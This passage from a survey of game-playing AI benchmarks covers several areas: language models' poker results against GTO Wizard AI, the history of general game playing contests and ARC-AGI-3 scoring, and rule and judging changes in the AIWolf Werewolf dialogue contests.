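| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 | Provost and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 ± 3.7 | Provost and colleagues |
| Slumbot (2022 match) | −19.4 ± 4.1 | Provost and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | Provost and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 2.3 | Provost and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 7.7 | Provost and colleagues |
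| GPT-4o | −60.9 ± 7.6 | Provost and colleagues |
| Always fold | −64.6 ± 1.7 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 | Provost and colleagues |
| Always check or call | −241.0 ± 13.4 | Provost and colleagues |
| Random actions | −284.9 ± 15.1 | Provost and colleagues |
| Always all in | −380.6 ± 2.2 | Provost and colleagues |

The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 took less than three years and is far too large to be luck. The order of the best models is much less certain. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 differ by 2.8 bb/100, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

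GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 in chips and Claude Opus 4.6 won 21, so by chip count alone both would have appeared to beat a superhuman program. After AIVAT's correction for luck, each had lost about 20 bb/100.

GPT-4o did no better than a program that always folds. (The summary table lists it at −64.9, which is even closer.) In theory, always folding loses 75 bb/100 to an opponent that never folds first. GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds its small blind, which gives the other player half a big blind. If it does so about one time in seven, the loss falls to about 65 bb/100, roughly the figure in the table.

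Some of the models' losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused cards of the same suit with cards of different suits in about 2 per cent of its hands. GPT-4 once described shared cards with three fives as five of a kind. These mistakes could be easy to fix, because ordinary software can read the cards for the model.

Li and colleagues' software labels the hand and the shared cards, looks up advice for the situation, and limits the model to a list of actions that experienced players consider reasonable. To find out how much of the score the language model earned, they replaced it with a program that always took the first action on the list. This program lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 without the rules.

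The model and rules together did better than either alone, by about 7.5 bb/100, or more than two standard errors. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to contribute something beyond the rules, though the experiment does not separate better card reading from better strategy. Li and colleagues call the system "solver-free" because it doesn't compute an equilibrium during play. However, the experts who wrote the rules had studied computed equilibrium strategies for years, so the system still benefits indirectly from solvers.

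Li and colleagues also conclude that their agents play better than Slumbot. GPT-5.5 with the rules leads by 13.7 bb/100, about three standard errors, and GPT-5.5 on its own leads by 6.2, which is not statistically significant. Both comparisons are indirect and assume that GTO Wizard AI is as strong in 2026 as it was when it played Slumbot in 2022. It may have changed, since GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* has a column for the version of the program each agent played. Direct matches between the agents and Slumbot could settle the question.

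### Mistakes that an equilibrium opponent does not punish

GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so some bad habits do not lower a player's average score against it. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last betting round and a player with a worthless hand can bet another 100 as a bluff. An equilibrium opponent calls half the time, so the bluff is as likely to win 100 chips as to lose 100. It earns zero on average, the same as giving up the hand, so how often the player bluffs does not affect their average score.

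An opponent who noticed that the player never bluffs would fold to every bet. The player's unbeatable hands would then win only the 100 chips in the pot. Against the equilibrium opponent, who calls half of the bets, they win an average of ½ × 100 + ½ × 200 = 150. A player who never bluffs therefore wins 50 fewer chips with each unbeatable hand, but only against someone who takes advantage of the habit.

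The same reasoning applies whenever equilibrium play mixes two actions. Both actions must be worth the same against an equilibrium opponent, or a player would do better by always choosing the more valuable one. Provost and colleagues found signs that language models mix their actions in the wrong proportions. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it re-raised with only its very best hands and called with nearly everything else, so a re-raise revealed a strong hand. Provost and colleagues consider the models "likely highly exploitable", but did not measure how exploitable they are.

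Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, measured this in smaller games. Their software generates new two-player betting games, and they could compute equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games in their benchmark. Ten language models played against these strategies. The five strongest, including GPT-6 Astra, broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. No player can do better than break even on average against equilibrium play, so this test is already saturated for the best models.

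To test whether the models randomised their actions, Shadarevian and colleagues chose situations where equilibrium play is random and gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all ten times in 91 per cent of these situations. The researchers then calculated how much a best response could win from this predictability if the model played perfectly everywhere else. On average it would win 0.13 chips per deal from the weakest models, 0.06 from the strongest group and only about 0.02 from GPT-6 Astra. In these games, at least, the weakness that play against the equilibrium opponent failed to reveal was small.

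The loss in hold'em could be much larger because a hand has many more decisions, and small games provide little evidence about this. Provost and colleagues hope to make GTO Wizard AI adapt to its opponents so that the benchmark can also punish these mistakes. Adapting would make the program a better test of exploitability but a worse fixed opponent, because a model's score would depend on how quickly the program learned that model's habits.

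A test can instead compare a model's choices with a computed strategy, without playing any hands. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a model chooses the correct action in 11,000 poker situations. GPT-4 did so 53.55 per cent of the time. But the test includes only situations where one action has a probability above 50 per cent in the computed strategy, and a model gets full marks for always choosing that action, so this test also misses mistakes in how often a model chooses each action.

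*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) instead measures a model's distance from the computed strategy by adding up the differences between their action probabilities. If the computed strategy bets 70 per cent of the time and checks 30 per cent, a model that always bets is off by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Written explanations of the strategy's logic reduced the models' distance from 0.211 to 0.100. The measure detects wrong proportions but does not show how many chips a model would lose because of them.

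### Fixed opponents, pools and trivial baselines

A fixed opponent and a pool of rivals can rank the same models very differently. Three models from Kaggle Game Arena's poker results also played GTO Wizard AI:

| Model | Game Arena pool, bb/100 | Against GTO Wizard AI, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Of the three models, Grok 4 had the best result in the pool and by far the worst against GTO Wizard AI, where it did about as well as always folding and trailed each of the others by more than three standard errors. One possible reason is that an aggressive style wins a lot from weak players and loses a lot to a strong one, as with the bankroll entries in the old contest. The formats also differ. Kelly lists adapting to opponents' playing styles among the skills that Game Arena's poker event requires, and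 models there could learn during an episode of 100 hands. The GTO Wizard Benchmark treats each hand separately. Both rankings can be valid, but a claim that one model "plays better poker" than another is incomplete unless the opponents are specified.

The advantage of a fixed opponent is clearest in comparisons over time. Slumbot's changing places in the yearly contest do not show whether it improved, and every yearly contest has a winner, however weak the field. With a fixed opponent, Provost and colleagues could measure a difference of 120 bb/100 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 without needing both to enter the same contest.

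Trivial baselines help readers interpret low scores. GPT-4 might well have won a contest against GPT-5.4 Nano and a program that always calls, but the comparison with always folding shows that it would have lost fewer chips by folding every hand. Baselines can also expose a badly designed test. In their training data for the first betting round, Zhuang and colleagues kept the natural mix of actions, and folding was correct 47.5 per cent of the time. They reduced this to 25 per cent in the test, so a model that always folds can't get nearly half the answers right.

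Dependence on one opponent also gives its owner considerable influence. GTO Wizard sells training software for poker players. Pitt and Robinson (2026) recommend the software in *GTO Wizard Review 2026*, on a page that offers new customers a discount. The company benefits commercially when famous language models lose to its program, and researchers must request access to test against the program. Because the program is proprietary, outsiders cannot calculate its exploitability as Johanson and colleagues did for the contest's limit programs. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero but do not report a measurement.

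PokerBench isn't a fully independent check either, because Zhuang and colleagues took its correct answers for the first betting round from GTO Wizard. They used a different program for the later rounds.

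## Unseen games in general game playing contests

Poker teams knew years ahead which game their programs would play, so they could compute a strategy on a supercomputer and submit the result. Teams in general game playing contests could not do this. AAAI (2010) announced a competition on "previously unseen games", in which a program received the rules at the start of a match and played without human help. It had a few minutes to prepare and then one minute for each move. If it ran out of time, the organisers' server chose a legal move for it.

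Secrecy doesn't stop entrants from studying what the games are likely to have in common, though, and the series ran for twelve years.

### Tic-tac-toe in Game Description Language

The rules arrive in Game Description Language (GDL), which treats a position as a set of facts and a game as a list of logical statements about them. Five statements from a description of tic-tac-toe might look like this:

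```
init(cell(1, 1, blank))
legal(P, mark(R, C)) <= true(cell(R, C, blank)) & true(control(P))
next(cell(R, C, x)) <= does(white, mark(R, C)) & true(cell(R, C, blank))
goal(white, 100) <= line(x)
terminal <= line(x)
```

The arrow means "if". The first statement makes the top-left cell blank at the start. The second lets player P mark the cell in row R and column C if that cell is blank and it is P's turn. The third puts an x in a blank cell in the next position if white marks that cell. The last two give white the maximum 100 points for a line of x's and end the game when there is one. Other statements define a line, pass the turn to the other player and keep the remaining cells as they were.

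Words such as "legal", "next" and "goal" have a fixed meaning in every game. "Cell", "mark" and "line" have only the meaning the rules give them, so an author could replace "cell" with a nonsense word throughout without changing the game. The program gets no picture of a board, and it has to derive even the list of available moves by logic in every position it considers.

### From rules of thumb to random playouts

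Search programs for chess rely on an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Chess programmers write this formula in advance, which is impossible for a game that hasn't been announced. The first general game players therefore used measures that make sense for almost any game. Genesereth and Björnsson list mobility (how many legal moves the player has), inverse mobility (how few the opponent has) and goal proximity (how closely a position resembles a winning one).

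Jim Clune's Cluneplayer won in 2005 with a refinement of this idea. It played practice games during the preparation time and used the results to decide how much weight to give each measure. The method failed badly in the last game of the 2006 final, a variant of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on limiting its opponent's options, and the best way it found to do that was to give away its own pieces, usually with no chance of capturing anything in return. Fluxplayer, by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher of Dresden, won the title.

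CadiaPlayer avoided the problem in 2007 by relying on Monte Carlo tree search instead of such measures. Świechowski, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Recent Advances in General Game Playing*, divide each round of the search into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the part of the game tree it has already stored, favouring moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
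2. **Expansion.** When it leaves the stored part, it adds the first new position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays on from there with random moves until the game ends.
4. **Back-propagation.** It adds the final score to the record of every stored position it passed through.

The program repeats these steps until time runs out and then plays the move that looks best. In the selection step, many programs choose the move with the highest value of

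Q + C√(ln N / n),

where Q is the move's average score so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and C sets how much the program explores.

Suppose a program has visited a position 100 times. It tried move A 80 times, averaging 0.6, and move B 20 times, averaging 0.5. With C = 0.5, A gets 0.6 + 0.5 × √(4.61/80) = 0.72 and B gets 0.5 + 0.5 × √(4.61/20) = 0.74. The program tries B next, because B's lower average rests on fewer trials and may be bad luck.

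The search needs to know only how to simulate the game and read the result, which GDL supplies. Genesereth and Björnsson call the effect "dramatic". CadiaPlayer won again in 2008 and 2012, Ary in 2009 and 2010, and TurboTurtle in 2011 and 2013. Sancho won in 2014 and Galvanise in 2015.

The method also works better in some games than in others. Świechowski and colleagues report that it does better in games that move towards an end by themselves, such as those in which players fill up a board. In chess, random play could continue indefinitely without an artificial limit. The method does worse in games with "optimistic moves", which win quickly unless the opponent finds the right reply. If only one reply in 20 refutes a move, a random opponent misses it 95 per cent of the time, so the move looks excellent until the program has explored the replies in some detail.

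Improvements to the search also helped in some games more than others. One of them, RAVE, credits a move with the results of every simulation in which it occurred, even if the program played it later in a different position. CadiaPlayer's developers found that RAVE helped in eight of nine test games, but not in Skirmish. An average over many games can hide such differences, and a different selection of games could reverse the ranking of two programs.

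### How little play decided a title

Eight different programs won the twelve contests. Better methods explain some of this turnover, but chance probably explains some too. Eight teams advanced from the preliminary round to a knockout, where each match was typically only three games.

A program that wins 60 per cent of its games against every rival, with no draws, wins a best-of-three match with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and three such matches in a row with probability 0.648³, or about 27 per cent. The best program in the field would therefore usually fail to win the title. Later contests gave losers a second chance in a separate bracket, which would have helped. The poker organisers were playing tens of thousands of hands per match in the same years, but they had only one game to test, while a general contest has to divide its time among many.

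Genesereth and Björnsson write that there is "no question" that the players of 2013 could easily beat the early ones, and given the change in method they are very likely right. But the yearly results don't measure that improvement, because the games and entrants changed and the contest kept no fixed opponent.

An annual exhibition match against a person gave a rough comparison with human play. The human won the first match, in 2005, and the computers won every later one that Genesereth and Björnsson report. One person in one match is a weak baseline, and that person has only the same few minutes as the computer to learn an unfamiliar game.

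### What entrants could still prepare for

The rules of every game were written in the same language, so teams could work on processing that language faster. Genesereth and Björnsson note that translating the rules into an efficient program before play starts can speed up the search by orders of magnitude without changing how it behaves. They add that a team could in principle turn a game's rules into a hardware circuit, though nobody had tried this in competition.

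Speed matters a great deal to a method based on sampling. If a random playout is equally likely to end in a win (scored 1) or a loss (scored 0), its result has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average then has a standard error of 0.05 after 100 playouts and 0.005 after 10,000. A program that processes the rules 100 times faster can therefore detect differences between moves that are a tenth as large, without having learned anything more about the game.

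Genesereth considers this kind of work real progress. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that a third generation of players had come to dominate the contest by making better use of the preparation time to process the game's description. His view is reasonable, because the skill applies to every game GDL can describe. Still, someone who read that a program "learns to play any game" might not expect its score to depend heavily on fast logical inference.

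CRIL's WoodStock, the 2016 champion, took this approach further. It translated the rules into a constraint problem, a set of conditions that a solution must satisfy, and used a solver to rule out impossible options early. It also recognised positions that were equivalent by symmetry, such as mirror images, so it did not search them twice.

Other preparation depended on which games the organisers tended to choose. Many were variants of known board games. CadiaPlayer's developers tested a technique that looked for the most common way of encoding squares and pieces in GDL. If the program found this encoding, it learned how much each kind of piece was worth and used this to guide its simulations. Nothing in GDL requires a game to have a board or pieces, so the technique relied on the habits of the people who wrote the games. The format was also predictable in other ways. All the games were finite,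 players could see the whole position, and the knockout rounds used only two-player games.

### New game types and hidden information

The organisers tried to make the games less predictable, and by 2013 they had begun to emphasise games made of several independent parts, such as "hodgepodge", which combines traditional games. If each of two parts offers ten moves, a player who treats them as one game faces 10 × 10 = 100 combinations per turn. Looking four moves ahead means considering 100⁴, or 100 million, sequences. A player who notices that the parts are independent considers only 2 × 10⁴ = 20,000. Researchers had published algorithms for finding such structure, but Genesereth and Björnsson report that no entrant had yet used them effectively in the contest.

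Hidden information was a bigger change. When the contest began in 2005, the organisers intended later editions to include games in which players see only part of the position. Such games pose a basic difficulty for tree search because it starts its simulations from the current position, which the player no longer knows exactly. In 2011, Thielscher published GDL-II, an extension of the language for hidden information and chance.

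The first contest to use GDL-II was a German event that October, according to the University of New South Wales. A forum post by alandau (2013), in *past competitions*, lists Ary as the winner of the classical track and a program called Fluxii as the winner of the GDL-II track. The international series still used games with full information in 2013, so it did not yet include the extension that would have tested entrants' habits most severely. That year, Genesereth and Björnsson described the existing players for hidden-information games as "rudimentary".

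Genesereth and Björnsson also proposed an "inductive" contest, in which programs would have to work out the rules from examples of play. Cropper (2019) later turned this idea into a dataset based on 50 games, including checkers and Sudoku. The best existing system for learning logical rules solved 40 per cent of the tasks perfectly. Cropper expected the dataset to grow as the competition added games every year, although the competition had ended three years earlier.

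### The end of the series

The series ended with WoodStock's victory in August 2016. The usual explanation is that it had largely served its purpose of stimulating research. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and other evidence only partly supports it. The field had a research community with its own workshops and doctoral theses. But Genesereth and Björnsson complained in 2013 that the technology was not widely used outside the field, and Genesereth hoped to apply it to corporate and government rules.

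Saturation is a poor explanation. WoodStock won the last edition with an unusual method, which suggests that there was still room for improvement, and no program came close to perfect play across all the games. Genesereth and Björnsson had also said that harder versions were available for when progress slowed, but none of them replaced the main event. Genesereth later recommended general game playing for teaching logic programming (Genesereth, in *General Game Playing*), where the entrants are students and the results don't need to measure the state of the art.

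### A second attempt with arcade games

The General Video Game AI competition began in 2014 and used unseen games that were simple two-dimensional arcade games instead of board games. The games are written in the competition's own description language, VGDL, so one piece of software can run any number of them. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016) describes the task as playing any given game without knowing it beforehand, with "very little room for game-dependent heuristics". Heuristics are rules of thumb, like those that worked poorly for Cluneplayer.

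The contest started with single-player games and later added a two-player track. In that track, the other player is a program with its own goals, so an agent has to handle an unfamiliar opponent as well as an unfamiliar game.

An analysis of the two-player entries compared them on four sets of games. A program based on Monte Carlo tree search won the overall championship, but one using a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm won the second leg. This method starts with many short plans, makes random changes to them, keeps those that do best in simulation and plays the first move of the best one. The two methods were close overall. Results from the second leg alone would have led to a different conclusion about which was better, although its games were supposed to measure the same general ability as those in the full championship.

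*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) has since adapted the framework for language models. The description language lets a tester write a new game in a few lines whenever the old ones become too familiar.

### ARC-AGI-3 and rules that nobody states

ARC-AGI-3, the most prominent current test of this kind, also withholds the rules. It belongs to a series that the researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and that the ARC Prize Foundation now maintains. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and has to try the actions to discover what they do and what counts as winning. The design resembles the inductive contest that Genesereth and Björnsson imagined, except that the agent explores for itself instead of watching others play.

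There are 25 public games with 183 levels in all, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 private games for a contest (*Schema* (2026)). Later levels of a game combine what the agent should have learned in earlier ones.

The foundation changed the scoring rule before the full launch. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a six-game preview that ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which left a lot of room for blind trial and error. The final version compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. If a person needs h actions and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for the level, up to 1.15. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person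 therefore scores 0.01.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with three levels, the weights are 1, 2 and 3. If an agent matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions as a person on the second and never finishes the third, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼ + 3 × 0)/6, or 25 per cent.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model on its semi-private games was 0.51 per cent, and by July the record was 7.78 per cent (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). By December the test was close to saturation, depending on the harness, which is the software that presents the games to a model and turns its output into moves.

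| Date, 2026 | System | Set-up | Score, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model at launch | Official harness | 0.51 | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 7.78 | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema harness, public games | 98.98 | Zeng and colleagues |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7 | ARC Prize |
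| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9 | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard harness | 49.8 | Faisal |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider adapter | 97.5 | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3 | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100 | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 81.2 | Faisal |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for both settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no frontier model on the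 official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are more than 20 points apart with the standard harness but 2.5 points apart with the adapters. Much of the difference may therefore come from how well they keep notes rather than how well they learn a game.

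GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. An agent can't score above 100 per cent on a game, however few actions it takes, so a later model that learned twice as fast would get the same score.

Zeng and colleagues' 99 per cent deserves less weight than the later figures, because they used the public games, reran any game that scored below 80 using a second model, and kept the better result. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games is much better evidence that models can cope with games their developers haven't studied. Even so, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the provider's servers to test a model that runs there.

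The contest on the private games avoids this problem because entries run without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar system built on an openly available model. That system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours of computing. Scores this high would be hard to explain by leaked games.

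Unseen tasks delayed ageing for much longer in the earlier ARC tests. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version, a set of static puzzles, stayed below 20 per cent for five years. The winning contest score on the second version rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Scores on the third rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, with an adapter, in about nine months. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version, focused on inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

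### New games from familiar families

Checkers on a cylindrical board was newer to CadiaPlayer than it would be to a language model. CadiaPlayer had no knowledge of checkers, and nothing in the rules indicated that people play a similar game. A language model trained on the web has probably read the rules of checkers and much strategy advice, and it may recognise the game. If so, a secret game that tests learning in CadiaPlayer partly tests recall in the language model.

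Generated games have the same problem. The betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues generated for *GENSTRAT* were new, but they belonged to a family best known for poker. The five strongest models broke even against equilibrium play, and their success may come partly from text about bluffing in their training data.

The ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also warns of "new forms of benchmark contamination". It links the reasoning performance of current models to how well their knowledge covers a subject. A model can benefit from having seen many similar puzzles even if it has never seen the one it is tested on.

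Developers can also learn what a family of games has in common without seeing the test games. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, but one of the submissions switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. His agents also test hypotheses about a game in short bursts and save the rules they confirm to files. The leading contest entry in June took a related approach. ARC Prize (2026) describes a small model that treated each game as a programming problem and wrote and ran Python code. These methods suit any game with a small grid and a few actions, much as CadiaPlayer's piece detector suited any game with a board.

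It is harder to tell how much of the original difficulty came from novelty. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, so some of the trouble that models had with the original games may have come from reading the grids. In the text versions, the paper also did not find the efficiency advantage that people have in the original games. The comparison is crude, as the paper acknowledges, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text.

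Familiarity is not necessarily a flaw in a test. Świechowski and colleagues point out that people naturally carry knowledge from one game to another, and the people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had presumably played games before. A model's prior experience is fair when the claim is that it learns a new puzzle game as quickly as a person, but showing that it can learn something unlike anything in its training data requires different evidence.

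GDL makes it easy to test whether a language model relies on familiar words. In the rules of tic-tac-toe, a tester can replace "cell", "mark" and "line" with nonsense words without changing the game. CadiaPlayer's basic search would play both versions equally well. A language model that did worse on the disguised version would probably have been relying in part on the original words. If its score stayed the same, it might have learned the game from the rules, or it might have recognised tic-tac-toe anyway, as many people would after drawing the board.

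## From a fixed protocol to open conversation in the Werewolf contests

A formal language also made the first AIWolf contests possible, because few programs could converse freely in 2014. Statements in the AIWolf protocol combine a small set of verbs with the names of players and roles. The organisers added the natural-language division later. Watanabe and Kano (2025) explain in *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions* that the protocol division ranks agents by win rate, while judges rate the conversation in the natural-language division.

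### What the protocol could express

| Protocol statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| COMINGOUT Agent[01] SEER | Agent 1 is the seer (usually a claim about the speaker) |
| DIVINED Agent[03] WEREWOLF | I checked agent 3, who is a werewolf |
| ESTIMATE Agent[04] POSSESSED | I think agent 4 is the possessed |
| REQUEST(VOTE Agent[03]) | Please vote for agent 3 |
| BECAUSE (DAY1 Agent[01] VOTE Agent[02]) (VOTE Agent[01]) | Agent 1 voted for agent 2 on day 1, so I will vote for agent 1 |

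Each statement has only one meaning, so an agent never loses because it misunderstood a sentence. The range of statements is also small. A five-player game with four roles allows only 5 × 4 = 20 different guesses that a particular player holds a particular role. Lies are easy to count, because a researcher can compare every DIVINED statement with the server's record of what the seer learned. Under these conditions, a win rate mostly reflects how well an agent infers roles, votes and chooses when to lie.

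The protocol leaves out everything that depends on wording. An agent can't dodge a question, sound nervous or win trust with a well-told story. The protocol would also be awkward for people to use, and the project's long-term goal is an agent that plays Werewolf with people. 狩野 and 稲葉 (2017) (Kano and Inaba, in Japanese) set out a plan for the natural-language division in *人狼知能大会における自然言語処理部門の構想*. They argued that Werewolf has the unrestricted conversation that dialogue research needs, while the aim of winning keeps the situation narrow enough for gradual progress. *Natural Language Task in AI Werewolf Contest* (Kano and Inaba, 2018) reported on the first natural-language contest, which included play with a human.

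Early entrants to the new division still relied on the protocol internally. *Overview of AIWolfDial 2019 Shared Task* (Kano, Aranha and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent called CanisLupus that talked like a detective in a mystery novel. If a sentence contained a player's name and the words "divined" and "werewolf", CanisLupus treated it as the protocol's DIVINED statement. It then decided what to do and filled in one of many prepared sentences.

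### Rule changes from 2019 to 2026

| Contest | Time to respond | Limits on talk | Players per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 seconds | – | 5 |
| 2023 | 5 minutes | 10 turns a day | 5 |
| 2024 | 1 minute | 5 talks a day per agent, 20 in total | 5 |
| 2025 | 1 minute | 4 talks a day per agent, 125 characters each | 5 or 13 |
| 2026 (as announced) | – | 4 talks a day in the new free-timing track | 5 or 9 |

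A game needs five players, but the 2019 contest had five Japanese agents and only one English one, so the organisers used Google's translation service to let the Japanese agents play in English. The agent Udon scored 4.0 out of 5 from the judges in Japanese but only 3.06 in translation, while CanisLupus rose from 3.52 to 3.93 and took first place. Translation may have changed the ranking, although different judges could also have changed it. Later contests ran separate games in each language, and the 2025 international contest used only English.

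Language models then made the five-second limit unworkable. One 2023 team reported that its agent took 15 to 30 seconds to write a statement. The organisers raised the limit to five minutes (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, *AIWolfDial 2023*, 2023) and cut it to one minute the following year.

Teams enter remotely, running their agents on their own machines and connecting to the organisers' server over the internet. 狩野, 渡邉 and colleagues (2025), in *人狼知能コンテスト 2024冬季国内大会自然言語部門の概要*, a report on a Japanese contest held in winter 2024, explain that they chose this arrangement to remove limits on computing resources, software licences and methods of implementation. Remote entry avoids the disk limits of the poker contest, but it leaves the Werewolf organisers without copies of the agents to run again in later years.

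狩野 and colleagues also found that the language models' statements in the winter contest were too long for speech, and suggested a length limit. AIWolfDial, the workshop that hosts the natural-language contest, allows 125 characters per statement in its 2025 rules, not counting spaces. An agent gets another 125 if it addresses a player by name, and the server cuts off anything beyond the limit. Using names makes up for the lack of eye contact and pointing, which people use to show whom they are talking to. The server also assigns each agent a name, age, gender and personality. In earlier contests, teams could invent their own characters, so judges were rating the choice of character as well as how consistently the agent played it.

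The 13-player track addressed a more basic problem. In 2023 the organisers doubted that language models could keep a true and a false account of themselves in mind at once, as a good liar must. They proposed larger games in which werewolves can "whisper" to one another in secret. Whispering lets researchers compare what a werewolf tells its partners with what it tells the village. It is impossible in the five-player game, which has only one werewolf. The 13-player version has three werewolves, six villagers, a seer and a possessed. It also adds a medium, who learns whether an executed player was a werewolf, and a bodyguard, who protects one player each night.

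For 2026, AIWolfDial announced a nine-player game to replace the 13-player one. The announcement gives no reason, but a smaller game needs fewer teams to fill its seats. A new track lets agents speak at any time, as people do, instead of waiting for the server to call on them. The organisers scheduled matches for July and August and the workshop for October.

### Judging the talk instead of counting wins

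For years the organisers did not use win rates in the natural-language division. Kano and colleagues gave four reasons in 2023. The organisers could not run enough games to cover the many combinations of roles and teams. Win rates make sense only if agents understand one another, and earlier agents did not. The aim of Werewolf is to play an interesting game, not just to win. Finally, the organisers wanted to measure the quality of the language directly, because an agent could win without meaningful conversation.

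One of the 2023 games illustrates the last point. On the second day three players were left: a werewolf played by the rule-based agent am, and two villagers. Am announced that it was a werewolf, and had also told the village "I want to eat delicious humans!" Announcing this can be a good move if the possessed is still alive, because the two of them can outvote the last villager, but the possessed was already out of the game. One villager called for a vote against am. The other, ChatWolf, said things that made little sense and voted with the werewolf, so am won.

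Judges' scores can also be misleading. The agent with the highest average score that year, sUper IL, used a language model to talk but chose its votes and other game actions at random. The judges still ranked it second of six for how well its actions matched its conversation, probably because its fluency impressed them.

The criteria also affected what teams built. ChatWolf's developers wrote that they prioritized fluent talk over winning because the evaluation criteria did not include win rates. Poker teams had likewise tailored their programs to a scoring rule.

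Preferring interesting play is a fair reason not to rank conversational agents only by wins. A werewolf that says almost nothing may survive often, but it is dull to play with and a poor test of dialogue. However, the contest has no criterion for how interesting a game was. Judges rate naturalness, consistency and character, and a game can have all three and still be tedious. If the organisers want interesting games, they could ask judges or human players to rate interest as well.

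In 2024 the organisers began to report win rates alongside the judges' scores, but warned that the number of games was small. Kano and colleagues argued that win rates could become a stable measure once the agents communicated well enough. The organisers had found five-point scores unstable and the work too heavy, so for the winter contest they hired four students to rank the agents in each game, with team names hidden where necessary.

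### The 2025 results and the agent "mille"

Eight teams entered the five-player track in 2025. Four human judges read ten games and ranked the players by five criteria, which Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *AIWolfDial 2025*, label A to E:

- A: Are the statements natural?
- B: Does the conversation take account of context?
- C: Are the statements consistent?
- D: Do votes and other game actions match the talk?
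- E: Is the language expressive and true to the assigned character?

The 13-player track added criterion F, evidence of team play. In the table below, ranks run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The wins come from all 120 games in the five-player track.

| Team | Built on | Rank for A | Rank for D | Games won | Published villager-weighted rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CanisLupus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.00 | 2.41 | 49 of 73 (67%) | 68.1 |
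| kanolab-nw | GPT-4o | 3.12 | 2.50 | 47 of 75 (63%) | 62.4 |
| sunamelli | GPT-4.1 | 2.16 | 2.25 | 45 of 75 (60%) | 60.3 |
| CamelliaDragons | GPT-4o | 3.12 | 3.04 | 40 of 75 (53%) | 55.7 |
| GPTaku | Rules, with ChatGPT for wording | 2.53 | 2.57 | 36 of 77 (47%) | 46.3 |
| yharada | GPT-4o | 2.12 | 3.33 | 34 of 74 (46%) | 44.3 |
| mille | Rules only | 4.14 | 4.35 | 34 of 77 (44%) | 47.7 |
| Character-Lab | GPT-5 mini | 3.66 | 3.25 | 26 of 74 (35%) | 34.9 |

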